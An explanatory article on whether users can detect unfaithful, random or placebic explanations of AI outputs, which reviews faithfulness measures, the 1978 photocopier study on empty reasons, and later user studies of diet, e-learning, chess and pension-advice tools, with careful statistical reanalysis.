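# Whether users can detect unfaithful, random or placebic explanations of AI outputs

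## What a bad explanation is, and what it means to detect one

Many AI systems give a reason along with their output. Software that screens loan applications lists the factors that counted against an applicant, software that reads medical scans highlights part of the image, and a language model such as ChatGPT writes out some steps before it answers. One aim of explainable AI, the research field that builds these explanations, is to help people decide when to follow a system's advice (its label, estimate, recommendation or answer) and when to reject it. That only works if people can tell when an explanation is worthless. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tested this by giving people empty, random or false explanations and recording whether they object and whether they stop following the advice.

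In one of the early tests, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half from TripAdvisor and half invented by paid online workers. The classifier gives each word a weight and adds up the weights to label a review genuine or deceptive. It labelled 87% of unseen reviews correctly. In one version of the screen, participants saw the label and ten words of the review shaded in blue, with darker shading for larger weights. Another version shaded ten words chosen at random. Both are feature highlighting, the marking of words or image regions said to have driven the output (on images, a saliency map). A participant who sees "deceptive" above a review with ten blue words cannot look up whether the words were chosen by weight or at random.

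### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the output, and plausible if it looks sensible to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), an opinion paper about language-processing software, Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers often failed to distinguish the two. Either property can occur without the other, so there are four combinations.

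Fake hotel reviews tend to be vaguer about where things are. If a classifier has learned this and treats words about rooms and floors as evidence that a review is genuine, then highlighting those words is faithful. It is also plausible, because a real guest can describe the layout. Highlighting can be faithful but look odd. In one deceptive review, Lai and Tan's classifier repeatedly highlighted the word "my", which did carry weight in the classifier, though few readers would associate it with lying.

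An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants guessed whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last, then saw predictions from an "AI" that did not exist. The researchers computed the predictions so that half would be wrong. They picked a line of each song's lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it to explain. ChatGPT wrote fluent paragraphs about perseverance and broad audience appeal. The last combination is an explanation that is neither faithful nor plausible, such as highlighting on randomly chosen commas.

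Jacovi and Goldberg worried most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and believes that the explanation describes the model's reasoning. Faithfulness is also different from correctness. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a system can give a wrong answer and explain it faithfully. Such an explanation is valuable because it lets the reader see the faulty reasoning that led to the answer.

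Checking whether people do better at a task with an explanation than without it does not test whether the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon prefer the answers with better-looking highlighting, and their decisions would improve. But every explanation would be false, because the highlighted text had nothing to do with the output.

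### Empty, random, swapped and misleading explanations

Experimenters have several ways of making an explanation bad, and the ways differ in how much a reader could hope to see.

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but gives the user no new information. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) wrote several for a diet app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, including "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." In the informative version, users read that the app works out their calorie and nutrient needs from the details and builds a meal plan on them. The placebic sentence is true, but a careful reader can tell from the sentence alone that it doesn't explain why the algorithm needs the details.

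Chance determines the content of a random explanation, as with Lai and Tan's shuffled blue words. If a review has 80 different words and ten of them matter most to the classifier, a random draw of ten will include 1.25 of those on average (10 × 10/80). Fidelity, the degree to which an explanation correctly reports what produced the output, is therefore usually low for a random explanation but need not be zero. The explanation looks insightful to readers if the shading falls on "luxury" and broken if it falls on "the" and "of".

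A swapped explanation is a genuine explanation of one case shown with a different case, such as the saliency map for one photograph laid over another. It has the length, style and visual texture of a genuine explanation, so users can detect it only by noticing that it doesn't fit the case.

A misleading explanation is one that someone makes or selects so that users will draw a false conclusion about the system or the answer. Everything in it may be true. For example, a lender whose model relies heavily on postcode and slightly on late payments could tell applicants only about the late payments. The maker of such an explanation is trying to avoid detection, and a reader who has only the explanation has little evidence that it is misleading.

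### Why one explanation cannot show its own faithfulness

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, are applied to the same review, which contains the words "luxury" and "my". Classifier A gives "luxury" a large weight and "my" none, while B does the reverse. Both output a 0.90 probability that the review is fake, and both screens highlight "luxury". Users of A and B see the same thing, although the highlighting is true only of A.

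The difference comes out only when someone changes the input and runs the classifiers again. With invented figures:

| What the classifier receives | A: probability of "fake" | B: probability of "fake" |
|---|---|---|
| The whole review | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The review without "luxury" | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Only the word "luxury" | 0.85 | 0.50 |

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines the two standard measures that correspond to the lower rows. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability falls when the highlighted words are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only the highlighted words remain, and lower is better. A's explanation scores better on both, with a comprehensiveness of 0.55 against 0.02 for B and a sufficiency of 0.05 against 0.40.

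Sufficiency and comprehensiveness don't always agree. Suppose a review contains both "luxury" and "amazing", and either word is enough to produce the label "fake". Highlighting "luxury" alone then does well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because the model still outputs "fake" when "luxury" is removed. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, among these two measures and a third, any pair can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. In their view, "faithful" leaves some choices open, and these have to be settled according to how the explanation will be used. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that strict faithfulness is unattainable, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information, and that researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs.

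Written explanations need other tests. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) describes one for models that judge how two sentences relate. The tester inserts a word, such as "blue", and the model's label changes from "neutral" to "contradiction". If the model's new explanation doesn't mention "blue", it has left out what changed the answer. The paper acknowledges that the added word may instead have shifted the model's attention to another part of the text, which then changed the label. Herrewijnen and colleagues note further problems with language models, which may keep predicting the same sentiment after every emotional word is removed from the text, and can change their answer when a comma is removed.

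Another approach is to ask whether the explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses other language models as the observers, and finds that language models' explanations of their own answers help on average. But about 7% of the explanations from leading models, and about 15% of those from two small ones, led every observer to the wrong prediction.

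A scientist can also change the model itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a 2018 result by Adebayo and colleagues that some explanation methods produce the same output after someone replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers. The output of such a method can't be a report on what the model learned.

Ordinary users run none of these tests. They have one input, one output and one explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from this that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation wouldn't need it. That seems right for users who have only the explanation, but a little too strong for users who know something about the system. Spillner and colleagues told their participants that the AI worked from the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. Some of the explanations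 nonetheless attributed the output to the singer's delivery or the song's tempo, which the system could not have obtained from those inputs. Participants could have caught this without understanding machine learning, but none remarked on it. One did notice that the explanations, each plausible by itself, contradicted one another, which users can check after seeing several cases.

### Trust, reliance and three levels of detection

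Trust is what users say about a system, usually on a questionnaire. Reliance is what they do, measured by how often or how closely they follow the advice. When the advice is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who values a flat at 200,000, sees the system's figure of 300,000 and settles on 250,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

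Papers often use "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably. Lai and Tan use "trust" for the share of cases in which people followed the classifier, which is reliance by the definitions here. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) cites their usage as an example of the confusion. The distinction matters because trust and reliance can vary independently. Scharowski and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, lists several studies in which questionnaires and behavioural measures gave different results, and notes that most researchers use questionnaires.

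The same split may appear in the Eurovision experiment. Of the 40 people who saw bogus explanations, 7 changed at least one answer to match the AI, against 10 of the 40 who saw predictions alone. On the trust questionnaire, scored from −2 to 2, the group with explanations had a less negative median, −0.22 against −0.55. Only 31 people filled in the questionnaire, and Spillner and colleagues found no statistically significant differences, so these results are little more than a reason to measure both answer changes and reported trust.

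"Detecting" a bad explanation can mean three things. Noticing is rating or calling the explanation poor. Adjusting is relying less on the advice because of the explanation. Telling apart is distinguishing faithful from unfaithful explanations better than chance. A person may notice without adjusting, and this may be sensible. If the classifier is right 87% of the time and the person does no better than chance, nonsensical highlighting is a weak reason to overrule it. Adjusting can also do harm. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans.

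For this reason some researchers study appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes as following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. But judging advice is a different skill from judging explanations, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system with the punctuation marks shows.

Telling apart is the hardest of the three to show, and studies that claim it need to compare how often people flag bad explanations with how often they flag faithful ones. This comparison is easy to leave out, but the flagging rate for bad explanations by itself mostly measures how suspicious people are. Suppose 60 of 100 people flag a random explanation as bad, and 50 of another 100 flag a faithful one. Discrimination, the difference between the two rates, is only 10 percentage points, although the 60% alone would suggest that most users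 recognise random explanations. The 60 who flagged the random explanation and the 50 who did not flag the faithful one were right, so 110 of 200 judgements, or 55%, were correct, where coin-flipping would give 50%. If only 10 people had flagged the faithful explanation, discrimination would be 50 points and 75% of judgements would be correct.

The 10-point difference may be due to chance. With 100 people in each group, its standard error is about 7 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −4 to 24. Even if a larger study confirmed the difference, the cause could be that the faithful explanations looked more plausible than the random ones. To show that people respond to faithfulness, an experimenter has to compare explanations that look equally plausible.

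Few early studies could have shown any of this. In *Should We Trust (X)AI?*, Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 comparative user studies from 2016 to 2019 and found two that varied the fidelity of the explanation. Fifteen of the 21 asked participants whether they trusted the model. Of the 17 that included explanations, only three asked whether participants trusted the explanation.

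### What three groups can separate

The usual experiment on explanations has two groups: one gets the advice alone, the other gets the advice with a real explanation. If the second group trusts or follows the system more, its designers may credit the information in the explanation. Eiband and colleagues objected that the mere presence of a reason might have produced the same effect, and proposed a placebic explanation as a further baseline. With three groups the total effect splits in two:

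(real − none) = (placebo − none) + (real − placebo)

The first part on the right is the effect of having any explanation, and the second is the effect of its content. If people follow the advice in 60% of cases without an explanation, 70% with a placebic one and 72% with a real one, the total effect is 12 points, of which 10 come from having an explanation and 2 from its content. The two effects can also have opposite signs. If the rates are instead 70%, 62% and 72%, an empty explanation lowers the rate by 8 points and the content raises it by 10. Researchers who compared only no explanation with a real one would find a gain of 2 points and conclude that explanations hardly matter.

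The same subtraction works for trust scores or accuracy. In one experiment in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), accuracy was 45.0% without an explanation, 45.8% with a placebo and 47.9% with a real explanation. The 2.9-point difference between no explanation and a real one divides into 0.8 points for having any explanation and 2.1 for its content. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the judges were two language models, so the figures only illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence about people.

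If users recognized a placebic explanation as empty and ignored it, the first part would be zero. A negative value is harder to interpret, since people might reasonably suspect that a system that gives empty reasons is badly built. The second part depends on the placebo matching the real explanation in length, layout and everything else except content. It also has the same weakness as the flagging rates. A real explanation can do better than an empty one because it is more persuasive, and a well-written false explanation might do better than the empty one by just as much.

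## Empty reasons at a photocopier and in a nutrition app

Eiband and colleagues took their three groups, and the word "placebic", from an experiment on whether strangers would give up their turn at a photocopier, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). Langer and colleagues suspected that people often react to the form of a request without taking in its meaning. If so, a sentence that only sounds like a reason should persuade people about as well as a real one.

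### The photocopier experiment

The participants were 120 adults using the library copier at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. An experimenter sat at a table within sight of the machine. When someone had put their papers on it and was about to pay, the experimenter walked over, mentioned having 5 pages (or 20), and asked to go first. One version of the request was simply "May I use the xerox machine?" The placebic version added "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a copier. A third version gave a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". Each participant heard one version, chosen at random. The experimenter then returned to the table and counted the participant's copies.

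The experimenters used that count to classify the favour as small if the participant had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and large if the participant had fewer. Eiband and colleagues describe the small favour as five pages and the large one as 20, but a participant with 50 pages who let in someone with 20 was doing a small favour by the original definition.

These are the shares of people who let the experimenter go first:

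| Favour | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

For small favours, an empty reason raised compliance by 33 percentage points, and a real reason raised it by at most one point more. For large favours, the empty reason had no effect, and the real one raised compliance by 18 points.

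The groups were small, and among people asked a small favour, only one person refused in each of the placebic and real-reason groups. The real reason had almost no room to do better than the empty one, so the near-tie of 93% and 94% is weak evidence that the two were equally persuasive. Langer and colleagues reported a significant result for small favours (p < 0.05), but that test compared the two groups given a reason with the group given none. For the placebic group against the no-reason group, Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often random assignment alone would produce a split at least this uneven, gives p of about 0.08. Using another method, Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, finds slightly stronger evidence of a difference, which he estimates at 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14, just over two standard errors from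 zero.

Showing that the empty reason works for small favours but fails for large ones is harder still, because it means comparing two differences. Gelman's estimate is again 33 points, now with a standard error of 19, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 70. The size of the favour was also not fully random, unlike the wording, because it depended partly on how much the participant had brought to copy. People with long copying jobs were more likely to end up in the "small favour" rows, and they may have differed from the others in ways besides how much the wait inconvenienced them. The linguist Mark Liberman raises this problem in Language Log's *Generalization and truth* (2009), suggesting that students, professors and office staff probably had different amounts to copy and different time pressures.

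### The mindlessness account

Langer and colleagues explained the results with the idea of a script, a familiar sequence of events that people can act out without thinking it through each time. Their script for the copier was roughly "favour plus reason, so comply". A listener hears a request followed by "because" and agrees without checking whether the words that come next explain anything. The researchers called this mindlessness, meaning that people ignore details that matter to their decision.

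If people are following a script, they should respond to "because I have to make copies" as they would to a real reason. If they are weighing the information, they should treat it like a request with no reason, since it tells them nothing new. Langer and colleagues also expected people to stop following the script when complying took more effort, because they would then have a motive to think about what they heard. The percentages in the table fit both predictions closely, although with groups this small, the fit could be partly luck.

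Langer and colleagues ran two further experiments by mail. In one, they sent a pointless questionnaire (one item asked whether cash or credit cards were more efficient) to 40 doctors and 40 people picked from the Manhattan telephone directory. They guessed that a signed request or an unsigned demand would look like normal correspondence, and that an unsigned request or a signed demand would not. Doctors returned 55% of the normal-looking letters and 32% of the others, while the telephone-directory group returned 20% of the normal-looking letters and 37% of the others. Langer and colleagues had expected the form of the letter to matter less to the telephone-directory group, and suggested afterwards that many of its members were used to a different style of letter.

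For the other experiment, they first collected 83 memos from secretaries' wastepaper baskets to find out what their participants were used to. Most were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo that asked only for its own return to Room 238, which did not exist. Nine of the ten who got an unsigned request sent it back, compared with 18 of the 30 (60%) who got another form. The difference is significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Since most secretaries returned the memo even when its form was unfamiliar, something else must account for much of the compliance. Returning a sheet of paper through the internal mail is easy, and a secretary might reasonably assume that someone had a reason for wanting it back.

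A similar objection applies to the photocopier study. The experimenters recorded only whether people complied, so they have no evidence on whether anyone found the reason strange. Liberman suggests that some people may have granted a small favour out of pity, bemusement or reluctance to argue with someone who talked like that. He also points out that the request without a reason was shorter, so it may have sounded more abrupt. "I have to" might also have suggested a pressing need. The experimenters could not distinguish people who complied mindlessly from people who noticed that the reason was empty but stepped aside anyway because waiting for five pages hardly matters.

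Langer and colleagues conceded part of this, acknowledging that their participants might have been thinking about something other than what the experimenters considered relevant. They said the stronger claim, that people's minds were relatively blank, would have to remain conjecture until someone found a better method. In *Matters of mind* (1992), Langer described mindlessness as relying too much on categories drawn in the past and so missing what is new in a situation. *The unbearable automaticity of being*, a later review, took up her doubt that people consciously process most of what they encounter and argued that conscious control is quite limited. But even if people act automatically much of the time, they could still notice that a stranger at the copier has given them a silly reason.

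### Folkes's replications and the popular version

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, returned to copying machines to test different reasons for asking to go first. In her first study, with 82 people, experimenters said either "because I don't want to wait" or "because I feel really sick". Both have the form of a reason, so a listener who responds only to the form should treat them alike, but fewer people complied with the first. Her second and third studies, with 42 and 96 people, also used the 1978 requests from Langer and colleagues. These got more compliance than requests with a reason like not wanting to wait, and neither study reproduced the 1978 pattern. Folkes concluded that people think about what they hear in such encounters.

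Folkes's first study is good evidence against the idea that any reason will do. It says less about empty reasons, because "I don't want to wait" isn't empty. The listener learns from it that the speaker is impatient and has no better claim to the machine than they do, and someone could easily notice a selfish reason and still accept an uninformative one. The failed replications bear more directly on empty reasons. But with 42 people spread over several wordings, they could easily miss an effect that exists, and as Gelman notes, Folkes did not repeat the original conditions and wording exactly. In her fourth study, she gave 69 undergraduates instructions meant to make them think harder about the requests, and found signs that they had. Langer and colleagues had never denied that people can think harder about a request when something prompts them to.

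In their published reply, which Gelman quotes, Langer and her colleagues said that nothing in Folkes's results would change their position that "People are sometimes mindful and sometimes not." That fairly describes their table, where the empty reason helped in one row and not in the other. It also makes their claim hard to refute, since any failed replication can be explained by saying that people happened to be mindful. The 1978 paper was more specific and named two things that make people start thinking, effort and a request in an unfamiliar form. A proper test would vary those two things and use far more than 15 people per group. Gelman looked for replications in 2024 and found only Folkes's.

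Most people who cite the experiment know a simpler version. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in a 2003 article based on his Nobel lecture, wrote that almost any statement with "the general form of an explanation was accepted". Liberman checked this against the table and found that people refused the placebic request half the time overall, and 76% of the time when the favour was large. More recently, the marketing professor Jonah Berger presented "because" as a magic word in a business book, and a news article about the book claimed that people were more than 50% more likely to comply with either request containing it. With small and large favours pooled, compliance was 37.5% without a reason, 50% with the placebic one and 62.5% with the real one. The placebic reason raised compliance by a third, or 12.5 percentage points, and Gelman puts the standard error of that difference at 11 points.

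### The diet app

The simpler version of the photocopier result suggests that empty explanations might also satisfy software users. Eiband and colleagues cite a warning by the researcher Adrian Weller that a company could offer "an empty explanation as a psychological tool to soothe users". To their knowledge nobody had tested this, so they built a mock diet app. They chose meal planning because, like the small favour at the copier, it carried little risk.

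They recruited 30 people aged 22 to 43, all with an IT background, and randomly assigned ten to each version of the app. Each participant planned meals for an imagined mother, a 47-year-old nurse who wanted to lose 4 to 6 kg in three months. Salad was her least favorite food, and she would rather eat something else as long as that didn't affect the result too much. The participant entered the mother's details on a phone, then chose breakfast, lunch and dinner from a recommended meal and its alternatives. The app always recommended salad for lunch.

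One group saw no explanations. The other two saw them when entering their personal details and again when choosing meals. For the details, the placebic version said little more than that the algorithm needed them, while the real version said what the algorithm calculated from them. On the meal screen, both versions said the recommended meal would give the user the best result. The placebic version's reason was "since it was calculated by the algorithm", while the real version said that the calories and nutritional values came from the user's personal details. The real version also showed the system's certainty level for a recommendation.

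Eiband and colleagues had fixed the app's recommendations in advance rather than generating them with an algorithm, so the "real" explanations were informative and plausible but no more faithful than the lyrics explanations in the Eurovision experiment. The experiment can therefore show how people respond to an explanation that contains little information, but not whether they would recognise a false one.

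None of the ten people in the group without explanations chose the salad, and all of them said this was because the mother disliked it. Four of ten chose it in the placebic group, the same number as in the group with real explanations.

Eiband and colleagues only described these results because the groups were so small, but Fisher's test can still be applied to the counts. If four of the 20 people in the no-explanation and placebic groups would have picked salad whatever they read, the probability that all four were in the placebic group is 4.3% (210 of the 4,845 possible sets of four). Adding the equally extreme case, in which all four were in the no-explanation group, gives p of about 0.09, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Pooling the two groups that received explanations, 8 of 20 against 0 of 10, lowers p to about 0.03. As at the copier, the evidence that some explanation has an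 effect is stronger than the evidence that an empty one does.

The tie between the placebic and real groups is also weak evidence that the two kinds of explanation are equally persuasive. With ten people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −43 to 43 percentage points, so real explanations could be much more or much less persuasive than placebic ones.

### A promise inside the placebo

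Even if a larger study found the same salad choices, something other than the explanation's emptiness might have produced them. The mother would give up salad only if she lost little by doing so, so participants needed to know how much better the salad was. The placebic text gave an empty reason, but it also told them something about this by claiming that the recommended meal would give the best result.

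Participants' accounts suggest that they took the claim in. All four who chose salad in the placebic group said they wanted the best result for the mother. Of the six who turned it down, three said they knew the algorithm promised a better result but did not want to ignore her tastes, and three found the information insufficient to override her preference. Four people also chose salad in the group with real explanations, but they cited the system's high certainty, which the placebic version did not show. People do not always know why they chose something, especially when asked afterwards, but these participants don't seem to have been reacting to the word "because".

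The laboratory setting also makes mindlessness an unlikely cause. Langer and colleagues had warned that people in a laboratory become self-conscious, which provokes thought and interrupts habit. Eiband and colleagues' participants had come to a laboratory, signed a consent form and read a scenario in which a diet conflicted with a dislike. A fourth group that read that the salad would give the best result, but was given no reason, would have shown how much of the effect came from that promise.

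The questionnaire is in some ways stronger evidence than the salads. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On four of the five statements about trust, the placebic and real groups had the same median, 4. On the fifth, about trusting the algorithm and its recommendations, the median was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebic ones and 5 with real ones. These are the numbers who agreed or strongly agreed with some of the statements, out of ten:

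| Statement, shortened | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm provides truthful information | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| The app and its algorithm are trustworthy | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| I have understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| The scope and content of the explanations were just right | 1 | 8 | 8 |

Two of 10 people without explanations reported trusting the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with 9 of 10 who saw placebic explanations. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.005, which stays below 0.05 after correcting for five trust questions. This is fairly good evidence that the placebic version raised reported trust, though the promise of the best result may also have contributed. Many people without explanations answered "neutral". Seven did so when asked whether the algorithm provided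 truthful information, which is a sensible answer from people who had received no information about the algorithm.

The last two rows of the table come closest to measuring whether anyone noticed that the explanations were empty. Eight of the ten people in the placebic group felt they had understood how the app processed the data, although its text had told them only that an algorithm used their details. Eight also thought the scope and content of the explanations were just right, the same number as in the group with real explanations. Their IT background does not seem to have made them more demanding. It may have helped them work out what the text left unsaid, since anyone who knows roughly how a diet app works can guess why it asks for a person's weight. Each participant also saw only one version of the app, so they had no other explanations to compare with their own.

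## Placebic explanations in learning and advice tools

The placebic text in the diet app seemed to raise trust, but it also promised users the best result, and Eiband and colleagues showed it to only ten people. Later researchers tried other placebic texts on schoolchildren, chess players and people choosing when to claim a pension. Most of these researchers also recorded what participants did, and two experiments tested people after the explanations had stopped.

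### Pupils who noticed and clicked anyway

Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, used Wiski, a website with over 1,000 multiple-choice maths exercises for high-school pupils. Its software estimates each pupil's level from past answers and picks seven exercises slightly above it. It then recommends the three it predicts the pupil will solve in the fewest attempts, based on how similar pupils did.

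Thirty-seven pupils aged 13 to 18 each solved five exercises and saw new recommendations after every one. Twelve got a real explanation, which included a statement that the exercise matched their level, a prediction of how many attempts they would need and a chart of their peers' attempts. Unlike the diet app, Wiski had a working algorithm, and this explanation included part of what it used. Another 12 read only that the exercise was recommended "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". The remaining 13 saw the recommendation without a reason.

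The pupils then answered a questionnaire with seven-point scales. These are the p-values for the hypothesis that the real explanation scored higher:

| Measure | Real against none | Real against placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| Benevolence | 0.030 | 0.074 |
| Integrity | 0.261 | 0.054 |
| Trusting beliefs (the three above) | 0.038 | 0.030 |
| Intention to return | 0.109 | 0.139 |
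| Perceived transparency | 0.002 | 0.041 |
| Combined trust score | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Single question about trust | 0.137 | 0.937 |

Real explanations beat the placebo on competence, trusting beliefs, perceived transparency and the combined score. On benevolence, they beat only no explanation. When pupils were asked directly whether they trusted the recommendations, real explanations beat neither the placebo nor no explanation. The 0.937 means that the placebo group tended to give higher answers than the group with real explanations. If we draw one pupil at random from each of these two groups, the one with the real explanation reports more trust only about a third of the time.

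These results are fragile because the tests were one-sided and Ooge and colleagues did not correct for running eight of them per comparison. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 0.006, and only the transparency result (p = 0.002) would remain significant. The combined score is also an odd measure of trust, because perceived transparency makes up a third of it. Pupils who noticed only that the real explanation explained something, and said so, would have scored higher on trust.

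The placebo did not significantly change any of the trust measures compared with no explanation, and the placebo group had the lowest median scores for competence and integrity. Ooge and colleagues say that most pupils noticed the placebo was meaningless, but they give no count. One pupil complained that "Wiski just says calculated by the algorithm", and another wanted to know why this exercise was the better one to solve. But a third wrote that the algorithm recommended the exercise and "thus I trust the algorithm". Two pupils in the group without explanations believed they had received one.

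After each exercise, pupils could take a recommended one or go back to the full list and choose for themselves. Pupils given real explanations took more recommendations than those given none (p = 0.007), and so did pupils given the placebo (p = 0.039). The placebo therefore seems to have raised reliance without raising trust as measured by the questionnaire. Ooge and colleagues treat the clicks in the real group as a further sign of trust, but by that reasoning the placebo group also trusted the site more than the group without explanations, and its questionnaire answers don't show this. A simpler explanation is that pupils went along with an empty reason because doing so was little trouble, as with a small favour at the photocopier.

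Some of the variation between pupils may reflect personality. In *The Drawback of Insight*, Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024) showed 225 American adults 60 blurred photographs, each with a label from a simulated classifier. One group read only the label, such as "This is a trophy." The placebic version added "because it looks like a trophy", and the meaningful version mentioned a gold-coloured cup and a white square base. Participants who were prone to unpleasant emotions, or less comfortable with technology, agreed more with unexplained labels than with labels that had either kind of explanation. These traits altered the effect of both kinds by nearly the same amount, which suggests that people reacted more to the extra text than to its content. The paper does not report whether placebic explanations raised agreement on average.

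### Explanations that are supposed to teach

People often read an explanation so that they can do the task without the system next time, so researchers can also test whether an explanation was empty by measuring how well people do later without it. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, compared placebic explanations with what they call actionable ones, which give users relevant and possibly new information that helps them decide what to do. If an actionable explanation works, people who have read it should do better once it is no longer shown.

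They first tried this with chess puzzles on two tactics, the fork (one piece attacks two others at once) and the pin (a piece can't safely move because it shields a more valuable one). Online workers who said they knew the rules solved up to ten practice puzzles. When they made a wrong move, a software agent recommended the right one. For one group it added nothing, for another it added a placebic sentence such as "This move is the most advantageous", and for the third an actionable one such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then faced up to five test puzzles without help. The score for a puzzle rewards both speed and accuracy:

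score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

A player who finds the two correct moves in 50 seconds without a mistake scores 0.10.

In the second experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 participants read about invented people and chose when each should claim Social Security, the US public pension, to get the highest lifetime payout. People who claim later get larger monthly payments but for fewer years, so the best age depends mainly on how long they will live. In ten practice scenarios, all participants saw the best age and their own error after answering. The placebic group also read sentences like "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The actionable group also read explanations, such as that this person would live long and should therefore file later to increase the monthly payments. Participants then completed ten test scenarios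 without explanations, with a bonus for accuracy.

| Average result | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score in practice (higher is better) | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Chess score in the test | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Claiming-age error in practice, in years | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Claiming-age error in the test, in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In both tests, the actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group (p = 0.02 for chess and 0.003 for claiming ages). During chess practice, while the agent was still helping, the placebic group had the highest average score and significantly outscored the group without explanations. The placebic explanations might have seemed effective from the practice scores alone. In the chess test, however, the placebic group's average score fell by about a fifth, while the actionable group's rose slightly.

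The evidence that actionable explanations are better than no explanation is weaker. The difference was not significant for chess scores or for claiming-age errors (p = 0.07), although the actionable group earned significantly larger bonuses than both other groups. Actionable explanations cut the claiming-age error by 0.35 years compared with no explanation and by 0.53 years compared with the placebo, because the placebo group's error was 0.18 years larger than that of the group given no explanation. That 0.18-year difference may well be chance, but if so, part of the 0.53 is chance too, and comparing with the placebo alone overstates how much the content helped.

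Shymanski and colleagues also wanted to show that the placebic text was useless for learning. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two groups are the same, so they ran equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is smaller than a bound the researchers choose. Errors in the placebic and no-explanation groups were equivalent with a bound of half a year (p = 0.036). But that bound is nearly as large as the gap between placebic and actionable explanations, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate benefit or harm from the placebo.

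The chess result is weaker evidence than the Social Security experiment, which had 63 people in each group and a simpler measure of error. Shymanski and colleagues dropped test attempts that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes, which left 208 of 371 attempts, from 70 people. Some of the discarded attempts probably came from workers who were not trying, but others may have come from people who had learned nothing, which the test was meant to detect.

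### Does any explanation satisfy people?

The chess paper claims that on questionnaires, "most explanations, regardless of quality or correctness, will increase user satisfaction". If this were true, a researcher who compared an explanation with no explanation would usually find that the explanation increased satisfaction, even if it was wrong.

Neither experiment supports the claim. Among the 96 people who answered the chess survey, satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, and averages tended to be higher in the group without explanations. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the explanations annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. That may be right, but in the Social Security experiment, too, people with placebic explanations were not significantly more satisfied with their practice than people with none (p = 0.61). Neither experiment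 tested the "regardless of correctness" part of the claim, since neither included a false explanation. The Social Security paper also cites Pias and colleagues for the finding that placebic explanations strongly improved agreement, but their published results do not show this.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that satisfaction ratings fail to separate empty explanations from useful ones. In the Social Security experiment, the placebic and actionable groups were about equally satisfied with the agent, and an equivalence test with a bound of half a point on the seven-point scale was just significant (p = 0.048). However, the rating averaged three statements, only one of which mentioned the explanations. The other two were about enjoying the agent and working with it, so someone could have found the explanations thin and still enjoyed the agent.

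Participants also rated three statements that measured more directly whether the explanations had helped. The actionable group's ratings were 0.30 standard deviations higher, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.09) but was too large to count as equivalent. An experiment would need about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. So users may have had some sense that the empty explanations were less helpful. In the smaller chess survey, however, average ratings were higher for the empty explanations.

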